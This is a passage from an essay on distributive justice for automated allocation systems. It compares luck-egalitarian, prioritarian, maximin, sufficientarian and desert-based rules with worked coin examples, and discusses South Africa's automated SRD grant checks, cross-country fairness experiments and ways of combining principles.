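Participants did respond when Andre told them what their particular low-paid worker would have done at the higher rate. He estimated from these decisions that 28 percent of people want to reward the effort workers would have made in equal circumstances, while 40 percent want to reward actual effort even when circumstances shaped it. Most of the rest were libertarians or egalitarians.

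In a separate study, participants judged everyday cases, including one about a Black employee who doesn't work for a promotion because a racist boss would never grant it. Although 81 percent considered the discrimination unfair, 96 percent considered the unequal outcome fair.

Roemer's rule would therefore give results that many people reject. Suppose the average worker at each rate is in the middle of that group's ranking. The rule would count 5.0 tasks at the low rate as equal to 16.8 at the high rate and divide the earnings equally, while payment by tasks would give the low-paid worker 23 percent. The majority may be wrong, but some of their caution is reasonable, because a rank comes from the behaviour of a whole group, and a particular low-paid worker might have done just as few tasks for 50 cents.

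### Anderson's critique

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) rejects the aim of neutralising luck, partly because she thinks luck egalitarianism is too harsh on people who choose badly. It seems to allow society to abandon an uninsured driver who causes an accident and is seriously hurt. People who take dangerous jobs or live where earthquakes are common could also lose their claims to help. She also argues that the view is intrusive, since officials have to judge how responsibly people live, and disrespectful, since people qualify for help because the state considers them inferior in some way. She thinks equality should be about how citizens relate to one another, and would guarantee everyone what they need to take part in society as an equal, even if their own choices made them poor.

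Cohen had already distinguished what people should have equal amounts of from how far to pursue equality. He joked about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asking people whether they were unusually happy, and treated such surveillance as a reason to limit the pursuit of equality, not to measure it differently. Similarly, a luck egalitarian can support emergency care for the driver out of humanity. This saves the theory, but a hospital's software would then need a second principle, from outside luck egalitarianism, to decide who gets that care.

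Other replies change what counts as a choice. Someone who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work had fewer options than people who could refuse it, so they would not be fully responsible under Arneson's test. Luck egalitarians can also pool the risks of people who made the same choice. If ten people knowingly take a one-in-ten risk of losing 100 coins and one of them loses, only luck separates that person from the other nine. If all ten pay 10 coins each, they share the loss without taking anything from people who avoided the risk. Neither reply helps the driver if he alone was reckless and had good alternatives.

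### The data the system must hold

The charge of intrusion is harder to answer for software because it can apply the rule only to facts it has. To rank job seekers by Roemer's method, an employment agency would need to know each person's circumstances, such as their parents' income and education, childhood health, disability, sex and ethnicity. It would also need a record of their efforts, including courses, job applications and reasons for leaving earlier jobs. For Cohen's version, the system would also have to know how people acquired their tastes and whether they could now change them.

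The age at which someone made a choice also matters. According to a Stanford University note on Arneson's theory, children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice until a certain age. If the agency counts school grades as effort, it holds a 40-year-old responsible for what they did at 12.

Recording more detail about circumstances can make the ranking worse. Ten circumstances with three possible values each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, types. With 100,000 job seekers, the average type has fewer than two members, so ranks within a type mean almost nothing. If the agency uses only four types, the ranks are stable, but luck within each type counts as effort. For example, if it records only whether parents went to university, two job seekers whose parents did not go share a type, even if one has rich parents and the other grew up in poverty. The richer one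 may rank higher because their parents could pay for courses.

The agency could store less personal data by calculating the ranks from past records and keeping only a table of them. It could then look up a new job seeker's rank and delete their answers. But the job seeker would still have to tell a public office about their parents' income and their childhood illnesses to get a training place.

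## Rules for equality, priority and need

A job seeker has less to disclose when a rule depends only on how people fare. An agency that wants equality, priority for the worse off or enough for everyone must know what each person has now, but it can ignore their parents' income and why they left earlier jobs.

### Four formulas

Let wᵢ be what person i already has, xᵢ what the system gives them, and hᵢ = wᵢ + xᵢ what they end up with. The system has R to divide among n people.

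**Equal split** ignores what people already have:

xᵢ = R / n.

In the running case, that is 120 coins each.

**Maximin** chooses the division that makes the smallest holding as large as possible:

maximise min(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ).

In the running case, maximin pays 100, 130 and 130, the same as equality of final holdings. Maximin ranks two divisions equally when they leave the worst-off person with the same amount. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off if those are also tied, and so on.

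**Priority** adds up everyone's holdings after giving more weight to coins that go to poorer people:

maximise the sum of hᵢ^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the sum of ln hᵢ if γ = 1.

The number γ measures aversion to inequality. One more coin for someone who has h coins adds about h^(−γ) to the total. If Chloe has half as much as Ben, a coin for her counts twice as much as a coin for him when γ = 1, and four times as much when γ = 2. As γ rises, the rule approaches maximin. When γ = 0, all coins count equally, which is also a moral position. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues the same about accuracy, since a model trained to maximise an unweighted average already embodies a view of how value should be distributed.

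A utilitarian might use the same formula for a different reason, because the same sum of money usually does more for a poor person's wellbeing than for a rich person's. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off even after allowing for this difference, so they would normally choose a higher γ for money.

**Sufficiency** requires a threshold, s. The system can maximise the number of people with hᵢ ≥ s, or minimise the total shortfall, which is the sum of max(0, s − hᵢ). With a threshold of 100, it has to pay Ana 70 coins and the others 100 each, and the rule doesn't determine who gets the remaining 90. With a threshold of 150, there are not enough coins for everyone. Maximising the number of people with enough brings two people to 150 and leaves the third with 90. The total shortfall is then 60 coins, the same as if everyone had 130, so minimising the total shortfall ranks the two outcomes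 equally. Minimising the sum of the squared shortfalls would give everyone 130.

### When moving money costs money

When coins can be transferred without loss, priority and equality of final holdings lead to the same division. For any γ above zero, moving a coin from a richer person to a poorer one raises the total that the priority rule maximizes, so the system keeps transferring coins until everyone has 130. The two rules lead to different divisions when redistribution shrinks the amount available, for instance through administrative costs or because people invest less.

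Suppose the product rule has already paid out, so that Ana has 210 coins, Ben 120 and Chloe 60, and half of every coin moved is lost. With γ = 1, taking a coin from Ana costs 1/h of her holding in the welfare sum, while the half coin that reaches Chloe adds half of 1/h of hers. The transfer is worthwhile only while Ana has more than twice as much as Chloe. If a fraction k of each coin arrives, the general condition is

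h(Ana) / h(Chloe) > (1/k)^(1/γ).

| Rule | Transfers stop when the richer person has | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Coins lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, γ = 0.5 | 4 times as much | 210 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Priority, γ = 1 | 2 times as much | 165 | 120 | 82.5 | 22.5 |
| Priority, γ = 2 | 1.41 times as much | 136.7 | 120 | 96.7 | 36.7 |
| Maximin or strict equality | The same amount | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 52.5 |

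With γ = 0.5, there is no transfer, because Ana has only 3.5 times as much as Chloe. Maximin transfers as much as strict equality does here, because every transfer helps Chloe, however little of it reaches her.

### The levelling-down objection

If coins taken from Ana or Ben could not be given to Chloe, the only way to make the three equal would be to destroy 150 of Ana's coins and 60 of Ben's, leaving everyone with 60. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who value equality for its own sake must consider this an improvement in at least one respect, although it benefits nobody. Prioritarians see no improvement in any respect. Plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, since Chloe has 60 coins either way, while leximin ranks the equal outcome as worse.

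Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell raised the levelling-down objection against fair machine learning in 2023. They found that methods for enforcing group fairness often work by making some groups worse off. Suppose a hospital's screening model finds 90 of 100 sick men and 70 of 100 sick women. The hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring alerts for 20 of the 90 men, but those men would go without treatment and no woman would gain. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell do not rule out levelling down, but find that the field rarely does the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

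They propose "levelling up" instead. The designer sets a limit on harm, such as the share of sick people denied care, that no group may exceed. If at least 80 percent of sick people in each group must get care, the hospital lowers the cut-off for women, accepts more false alarms among them and leaves the men at 90 percent.

Levelling up works only if the hospital has spare capacity. If it can treat just 160 people, treating 80 women means treating ten fewer men. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses like these, which a fixed budget makes unavoidable, from losses that the fairness method causes by changing how many people the system selects. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that levelling up also leaves open which measure should reach the minimum. It could be the share of a group that the system selects, the share of sick people it finds or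 the share of its alerts that are correct.

Levelling down has also happened outside simulations. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing, so that their viewers would better match the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. Under the settlement's metrics, Meta did not have to maintain the total number of views.

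An overview of the debate from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) lists three of the replies open to egalitarians. They can say that destroying Ana's coins is better in one respect but worse overall, because welfare matters too. They can value equality only under certain conditions, such as when it benefits someone. Or they can treat inequality as bad for the people who live with it, in which case Chloe does gain when Ana's lead shrinks.

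Even if levelling down is better in only one respect, a large enough reduction in inequality can outweigh a small enough loss if equality has any weight of its own. The system should then sometimes harm one person without helping anyone. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that the usual attempt to avoid this, combining equality with other values, is inadequate. Some egalitarians instead deny that levelling down is always wrong. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) takes this position against Savulescu and Cameron, who had supported confining only the elderly during the pandemic, partly because confining everyone would level down.

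Making equality conditional is the easiest of these replies to implement in software. Meta's system, for example, could equalise audiences as long as total views did not fall.

### Objections to thresholds and maximin

The philosopher Paula Casal agrees that it matters whether people have enough, but thinks other things still matter once they do. With a threshold of 100 coins, a sufficientarian would not object if all 90 remaining coins went to Ana, giving her 190 while Ben and Chloe have 100 each. Casal thinks inequalities like this can still be unfair. The same objection applies to minimum rates in machine learning. A system required to select at least 30 percent of each group passes even if it selects 31 percent of one group and 90 percent of another.

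A higher threshold leaves less inequality above it, but makes it harder to justify ignoring everyone who has just crossed it. The version that maximizes the number of people who reach the threshold can also neglect the poorest. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the system has five coins to give to two people, one with 95 and one with 20. It gives all five to the person with 95, because only that person can reach the threshold.

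Maximin has the opposite fault. The economist John Harsanyi imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the other patient would gain far more. Rawls replied that his principle does not cover small-scale decisions, but this doesn't help a designer whose system makes them. A priority rule can limit how much better-off people give up for worse-off people. If Chloe has 60 coins and Ben has 120, maximin would not take one coin from Chloe to give Ben a thousand. A priority rule with γ = 2 would take the coin if Ben gained slightly more than four.

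When resources are scarce, ranking people by need can also create large gaps between groups with similar needs. Suppose two districts have 100 applicants each. In the north, 20 applicants score 9 out of 10 for need, in the south 20 score 8, and everyone else scores 5. With 40 places, each district gets 20. If the budget falls to 20 places, the north keeps all of its places and the south loses all of its own, although their neediest residents differ by only one point. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) finds that prioritisation alone can produce such gaps, and warns against using efficient ranking to justify cutting supply. Lotteries and queues are arguably fairer procedures, but the paper accepts that they may be hard to defend when some people's needs are much more urgent than others'.

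### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It started at 350 rand a month and now pays 370, about $23. A person qualifies only if they receive no more than 624 rand a month in income or financial support. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, notes that this limit matched the national food poverty line when the government agreed to it in 2022. A sufficientarian could easily defend a limit set at that line.

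The social security agency, SASSA, accepted applications only online and checked them automatically. It searched government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs for signs of other support. It also asked banks how much money had entered each applicant's account that month, and rejected people whose deposits exceeded 624 rand. If the bank check and the government records disagreed, SASSA used the result of the bank check.

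Deposits are a poor measure of whether people can support themselves. Suppose a woman with no income receives 700 rand from a neighbour to buy his medicine. The system counts the money as hers and refuses the grant. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley says the system should not have treated deposits such as loans and money received for somebody else as regular income. Some applicants also share an account with relatives. The system can also approve someone who has an income, because a bank check can't detect wages paid in cash. The government records were often out of date, so people could still appear in them after a job or course had ended.

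Nobody has measured the number of wrongful rejections precisely. The two organisations that challenged the rules in court, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, cited a 2021 report suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent. The report inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and the judge recorded it as the organisations' argument, not as a finding. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government made online applications compulsory and the bank check decisive. But it also lowered the income limit to 350 rand that month, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the checks. The limit rose to 624 rand only after another organisation, Black Sash, went to court.

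Appeals could correct few of these mistakes because the rules barred new evidence, and an appeal that repeats the same checks will usually repeat their errors. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), the applicants later told the appeal court that 99 percent of appeals failed, though that figure doesn't prove that the original decisions were wrong.

In January 2025, Twala declared the online-only requirement, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional, though he agreed that the government needed safeguards against fraud. He defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money that they have a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the neighbour's 700 rand would not count. He also concluded that the government had used the barriers to save money. The government estimated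 that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

The income limit had also become too low. It stayed at 624 rand while the food poverty line rose to 760 in 2023 and 855 by 2026, so even a perfectly accurate income check would have turned away people who could not afford enough food. Twala ordered the government to plan increases in both the limit and the grant. A fixed payment also creates a sharp jump at the limit. Someone with 620 rand ends up with 990, while someone with 630 gets no grant. Payments that shrink as income rises would avoid this, but they would require a more accurate measure of income than deposits.

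The government defended its rules before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the government's lawyers said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". They admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and correct the records. The Treasury put the cost of the changes at 93 to 139 billion rand a year. The applicants' lawyer replied that these were the highest possible costs and that the 20-rand increase in 2024 had cost less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget.

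If the state can't afford to pay everyone below the income limit, it could lower the limit, pay smaller grants or serve the poorest first. But cost doesn't justify counting money for a neighbour's medicine as income. Inaccurate checks like this save money by excluding people because someone else's money passed through their account.

Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. A permanent basic income policy is on hold until the judgment because the government designed it around the rules the court is reviewing.

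## Whether to build in a single theory

The rules described so far divide the same 360 coins very differently. The table assumes that Ana, Ben and Chloe invested separately and made no agreement about sharing.

| Rule | Who could support it | Facts it needs | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Libertarians; desert theorists who reward contribution | What each investment returned | 180 | 120 | 60 |
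| Investment rule | Desert theorists who reward effort; luck egalitarians who count only the multiplier as luck | Amounts invested | 135 | 135 | 90 |
| Equal split | Strict egalitarians who count only the new coins | Number of people | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Equal final holdings | Strict egalitarians who also count Ana's spare coins; prioritarians; supporters of maximin | What each person already has | 100 | 130 | 130 |
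| Relative-investment rule | Desert theorists who reward sacrifice; luck egalitarians who also count inheritance as luck | Inheritances and amounts invested | 72 | 144 | 144 |

Sufficientarianism is missing because it may leave some of the coins unassigned.

Ana's share ranges from 72 to 180 coins across the five rules. Chloe's rises whenever Ana's falls, so the two would rank the rules in opposite orders. A designer who implements one of the rules settles the conflict between Ana and Chloe.

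### The case for a single theory

A rule based on one theory is easy to state and check. Chloe put in 20 of the 80 coins, so under the investment rule she gets a quarter of the 360. She can redo the calculation herself, and an auditor can repeat it for everyone. If she objects, she can argue that the system recorded her investment wrongly or that the rule unfairly ignores how little she had to invest. If she received 97 coins from an unexplained mixture of principles, she couldn't tell which principle had reduced her share.

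A single theory also keeps different offices from treating the same person differently. Suppose an employment agency's northern office gives its last training place to the applicant in the greatest hardship, while its southern office gives it to the one with the longest work record. An applicant's chances then depend on where she lives. But the agency can't choose a theory just by requiring that like cases be treated alike, because theories differ on which cases are alike. The investment rule treats Ana and Ben alike because each invested 30 coins, while the relative-investment rule treats Ben and Chloe alike because each invested everything they had.

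A system that mixes principles needs weights, and a programmer can set these without anyone else noticing. A single theory doesn't need these weights, but it may have its own settings. Prioritarians must choose γ, sufficientarians a threshold, and luck egalitarians a list of circumstances. In the earlier example with costly transfers, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 cost Ana 73.3 coins. Naming the theory is therefore not enough to make a system transparent, and the designer should also publish the settings.

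Derek Leben, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended a Rawlsian standard for AI. In 2017 he proposed one for self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. The car would estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and choose the manoeuvre with the highest minimum chance. His 2025 book, *AI Fairness*, extends the Rawlsian approach to decisions about jobs, loans and other important goods. According to Penguin's description of the book, a model usually can't satisfy every group fairness metric at once, so a company has to decide which one is the correct measure of fairness. Leben proposes evaluating AI systems by a theory of justice.

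The conflict between metrics forces a choice within each system, but that doesn't mean the same theory should govern all of them. Maximin also remains open to Harsanyi's objection. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two people survival chances of 10 and 90 percent, and another gives both 11 percent. Leben's rule for cars chooses the second, which lowers one person's chance by 79 percentage points to raise the other's by one.

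### Disagreement and the designer's mandate

Rawls later stressed, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that careful, well-meaning people reach different moral conclusions because the evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, many concepts are vague, and their judgments reflect different experiences of life. Gabriel made a related argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

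Designers also lack a mandate to settle the disagreement. Voters can remove a legislator who adopts a bad theory of justice, but not an engineer at a software contractor, and they rarely know the engineer made a choice. This objection is most serious when a public agency is the only source of a good, and weaker when people can read a private organisation's terms and go elsewhere.

The objection that designers lack the authority to choose a theory of fairness on their own applies to mixtures as well as single theories. An engineer who weights need at 60 percent and contribution at 40 percent has no more authority than one who considers only need. But if a parliament decides that a benefit should be distributed according to need, the agency's software can implement that one principle with a clear mandate.

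The disagreement may also matter less in practice than in theory. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had inherited and invested the same amounts and had the same multiplier, every rule in the table would give each of them 120 coins. An agency can run several rules on last year's applications, count the decisions that differ between them, and focus public debate on those cases.

### What people choose in experiments

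Neither strict egalitarians, liberal egalitarians nor libertarians had a majority among the business students whom Cappelen and colleagues studied. The students were dividing money between themselves and someone else, so the researchers had to separate what they thought fair from what they wanted to keep. In the model, a person keeps

y = m + cX,

where X is the total, m is the amount the person considers their own fair share, and c is the strength of self-interest relative to fairness. The median student, if they thought an equal split of 1,000 kroner was fair, would keep about 650, so c is 0.15.

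Each student proposed a division in two different pairings. Self-interest makes people keep more in any pairing, but the fair share, m, depends on who invested more and who had the higher multiplier, so the pattern of offers gives evidence about which ideals the students held. That evidence was not enough to classify individuals, because 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. The estimates describe the group, and they assume that everyone held one of those ideals.

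*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, September 2026) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant saw a pair of workers, one of whom had received $6 and the other nothing. With nothing to gain themselves, participants could leave the split alone, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or equalise it. Some learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had performed better. For a third group, the winner was again random, but half of any money moved was lost.

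Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports how much inequality participants left between workers, on a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker had everything). The average was 0.37 when the inequality came from a lottery, 0.42 when it came from a lottery and redistribution was costly, and 0.68 when it came from performance. The source of an inequality therefore mattered much more to people than the cost of reducing it.

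*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains how to use such choices to estimate the share of people of each type. Suppose 75 percent of a country's participants accept some inequality when it comes from performance, and 30 percent accept it when it comes from luck. The 25 percent who equalise even when performance differs count as egalitarians, and the 30 percent who accept inequality from luck count as libertarians. The remaining 45 percent are meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck.

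By this measure, Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Richer countries tend to have more meritocrats (the correlation between the meritocratic share and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62). Meritocrats make up a small share of people in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. Majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, and the libertarian view was most common in those two countries, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*.

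But leaving the money where it is may not express a libertarian belief. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France. Half saw a starting split of 12 to 0, and half saw 7 to 5. Chinese students left the starting split unchanged more often than French students in both versions. Someone who liked large inequalities would have moved money from the loser to the winner when the split was 7 to 5.

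Among the students who changed the split, the Chinese also distinguished luck from merit. When the split started at 12 to 0, they redistributed about as much as the French. This comparison excludes everyone who left the split alone, including any who thought it fair, so it can't show that China has few libertarians. But it does show that reluctance to interfere can look like a theory of justice in a survey. The researchers found this reluctance mainly among students from working-class and farming families, and suggest that it reflects a weaker sense of political agency.

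Many people also fit none of the standard types. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave 271 Cornell business students the same kind of choice and compared them with four samples of the American public. Three samples came from studies by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), Cohn and colleagues (2023), and Harrs and Sterba (2025), and the fourth came from the Survey of Consumer Expectations.

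| Sample | Libertarian | Meritocratic | Egalitarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | 40% | 37% | 9% | 15% |
| Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden | 29% | 38% | 15% | 18% |
| Cohn and colleagues | 13% | 60% | 17% | 9% |
| Harrs and Sterba | 9% | 45% | 15% | 31% |
| Cornell MBA students | 23% | 23% | 10% | 44% |

The share of MBA students who were unclassified was 44.3 percent, with a standard error of about 8 points, and 49.4 percent when the researchers used several decisions from each student. The largest recognisable group among them, about a fifth of all the students, redistributed more after a lottery than after a difference in performance but still let the lottery winner keep more than the loser. Preuss and colleagues count these students as unclassified, but the definitions that Almås and colleagues gave in 2022 would classify them as libertarians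 because they accepted some inequality from luck.

The MBA students also cared far more than the public about the cost of redistribution. When half the money moved was lost, they left inequality 0.21 points higher. In a representative American sample, the increase was 0.01 points and not statistically significant. This is a reason not to let the managers who commission allocation systems rely on their own sense of what most people think is fair.

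### What the experiments can and cannot show

These percentages can't establish which theory is right, because whether a theory is right doesn't depend on how many people hold it. Majorities have been wrong about justice before, as when they supported slavery and the exclusion of women from voting.

The results do bear on some arguments for particular theories. Miller appeals to common beliefs about desert, so evidence about those beliefs matters to his case. Rawls wanted principles to fit people's considered judgments, but a quick choice about $6 may not reflect much consideration. The evidence also matters to a public agency, which needs to know how many people will see its rule as legitimate.

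The experiments often can't distinguish between theories that favor the same division. A participant who gives more to the better performer may agree with Miller that people deserve rewards for using their talents, or may be a luck egalitarian who assumes that the winner tried harder. The study counts both as meritocrats, but they would disagree about a system that adjusts for talent or upbringing.

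Views of fairness can also depend on the setting. Freyer and Günther found that Americans mostly let workers pass earned money on to friends, but Lu's *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (2024) found that Americans strongly disliked inequalities created by transfers from parents. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu argue that researchers should not assume people have fixed fairness types, because institutions and framing can make different ideals seem relevant. They also point out that most experiments involve two people, while real policies affect whole populations. The common worry about relying on unpaid surveys seems less serious, since Hufe and Weishaar's *Just Cheap Talk?* (2025) got nearly identical results from unpaid survey questions and paid experiments. Most of their respondents also took positions between strict egalitarianism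 and libertarianism.

### One theory for each domain

If people apply different ideals in different settings, perhaps allocation systems should too. Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the best-known defence of this view, argues that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should go to those who need it, and ordinary commodities can go to whoever pays. He particularly objects when success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when money buys political power.

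In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller instead focuses on the relationship between people. He thinks need should govern close communities such as families, desert should govern associations that people join for economic gain, and equality should govern citizenship. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are business partners, this points towards the product rule or the investment rule. If they are siblings sharing a family fund, the one in greatest need comes first. If they are citizens receiving a public dividend, each gets 120 coins. The system therefore needs information about how the three are related, which is missing from its records.

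Elster's research on local justice supports part of this picture as a description of practice. He found that institutions use different principles to allocate goods such as kidneys, college places and protection from layoffs. Four common uses of allocation systems show how far the approach helps.

Loans seem to be a market matter, so a lender may rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. But a mortgage can also determine which neighbourhood a family lives in and which school its children attend. If family wealth makes the mortgage possible, money brings an educational advantage, the kind of spillover Walzer opposes.

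In hiring, Miller thinks the best-qualified applicant normally deserves the job. Walzer thinks nobody deserves a job in advance, and that employers owe applicants only equal consideration of their relevant qualifications. When one applicant scores 84 and another 83, Miller's view favours the first if the scores are reliable, while Walzer's gives the employer more room to choose.

Benefits for people who can't support themselves fit the principle of need. An employment agency's training places are harder to classify, because they could count as help for people in need, an investment in skills or a service that citizens share equally.

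Organs should go to people who need them, but need can mean urgency or the capacity to benefit. Suppose one patient will die within a month without a liver transplant and would gain two years from it. Another can survive for a year without a transplant and would gain ten years from it. The first patient's need is more urgent, but the second would benefit more.

The domain approach rules out some options, such as auctioning livers or giving surgeons' jobs to the poorest applicants, but it doesn't settle disagreements within a domain. People may not even agree on what a good means. Dworkin made this objection in his review of Walzer's book, pointing out that Americans disagree about whether medical care should be distributed by need or by the market.

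### What the law already fixes

The law also removes some options. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 bans the sale of organs, so a hospital can't auction them. An agency that pays a statutory benefit must apply the conditions in the statute and can't decide to reward past contributions instead.

A luck egalitarian hiring system would face particular legal difficulties. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not score such a test by Roemer's method with sex as one of the circumstances, because the method would then compare women with women and men with men. The ban does not cover parental education. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin,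 which a full record of circumstances would contain.

American disparate-impact law covers rules that don't mention a protected group but exclude its members more often than others. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer that uses such a rule must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people.

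The federal government has retreated from enforcing this principle. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this form of liability from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But workers can still sue under the employment statute, because an executive order can't repeal it.

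The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems for hiring, consumer credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. It requires their providers to manage risks, check data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. They concern how a company builds and supervises a system and leave the choice of distribution rule largely open, so a pay system that rewards contribution and one that rewards effort could both comply.

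## Combining several principles in one score

The law can also require an allocation system to serve several principles at once. American regulations require the network that allocates donated organs to rank patients by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access to transplantation and place organs efficiently (Miller and Alcorn, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, 2021). These aims conflict whenever the most urgent patient is not the one who would live longest with a new organ, so someone must decide how to combine them.

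### Strict order, floors and weighted sums

Under a **strict order**, the system applies one principle first and uses the next only to break ties. Rawls ranked his principles this way, putting basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle third. A strict order needs no weights, but even the smallest difference on the first principle overrides any difference on the second. If a hospital ranks patients by urgency and then by benefit, a patient expected to live 30 days without treatment comes before one expected to live 31, even if the second patient would gain ten more years from treatment.

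Sorting people into broad bands reduces this problem but creates another at the boundaries between them. Until 2023, the American network sorted lung patients into 36 classes and scored them only within each class. Patients within 250 nautical miles who had the donor's blood type came before patients with a compatible type. According to Miller and Alcorn, a patient 251 miles away with a compatible type and much more urgent need could not move ahead of a patient 249 miles away with the identical type.

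A **floor** guarantees everyone a minimum, and another rule divides what remains. Suppose the system in the running case guarantees 100 coins each and otherwise follows the product rule. Chloe produced only 60, so she gets 100. Ana and Ben divide the other 260 in proportion to the 180 and 120 they produced, which gives them 156 and 104. The program then has to check that these shares also meet the floor. With a floor of 110, the same calculation would leave Ben with 100, so he would have to be raised to 110 and Ana would get 140.

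A **weighted sum** multiplies the allocation under each principle by a weight and adds the results. If the equal split has weight w and the product rule has weight 1 − w, Chloe gets 60 + 60w coins, which is 100 when w is two-thirds.

| Method | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order: maximin on the 360 coins alone, then contribution | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Floor of 100, with the rest divided by product between Ana and Ben | 156 | 104 | 100 |
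| 100 each, with the remaining 60 divided by product among all three | 130 | 120 | 110 |
| Weighted sum: two-thirds equal split, one-third product rule | 140 | 120 | 100 |

In the first row, contribution has no effect because maximin leaves no ties to break. All four rows leave out the 30 coins that Ana did not invest. If they were included, maximin would pay 100, 130 and 130. The second and third rows are both natural readings of "guarantee everyone 100 and divide the rest by product", so a designer has to specify which one they mean.

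The floor of 100 and the weighted sum both give Chloe 40 more coins than the product rule does, but they take them from different people. The floor takes 24 from Ana and 16 from Ben, while the weighted sum takes all 40 from Ana. If the three had produced only 300 coins in the same proportions, the floor would give each of them 100 and leave nothing to reward contribution. The weighted sum would still reward contribution, but Chloe would get only 83.

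### Experiments on floors

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which principles people choose when they don't know their own position. *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes their experiments, in which groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland learned four rules for distributing income. The rules were to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. Each group had to agree on one rule. A random draw then put each member into an income class, which determined their payment.

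Nearly four in five groups chose the guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income. Suppose one distribution has a lowest income of $12,000 and an average of $30,000, while another has a lowest income of $13,000 and an average of $24,000. A group that set the guaranteed minimum at $12,000 would pick the first because its average is higher, while a group that wanted to maximise the lowest income would pick the second.

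These results count against Rawls's claim that people who don't know their own position would choose maximin. They are weaker evidence for any particular floor, because the groups had to set their own and not all chose the same level. They also don't show that people want to reward contribution above the floor, since the rule there was to maximise the average.

### Why one principle may not be enough in medicine

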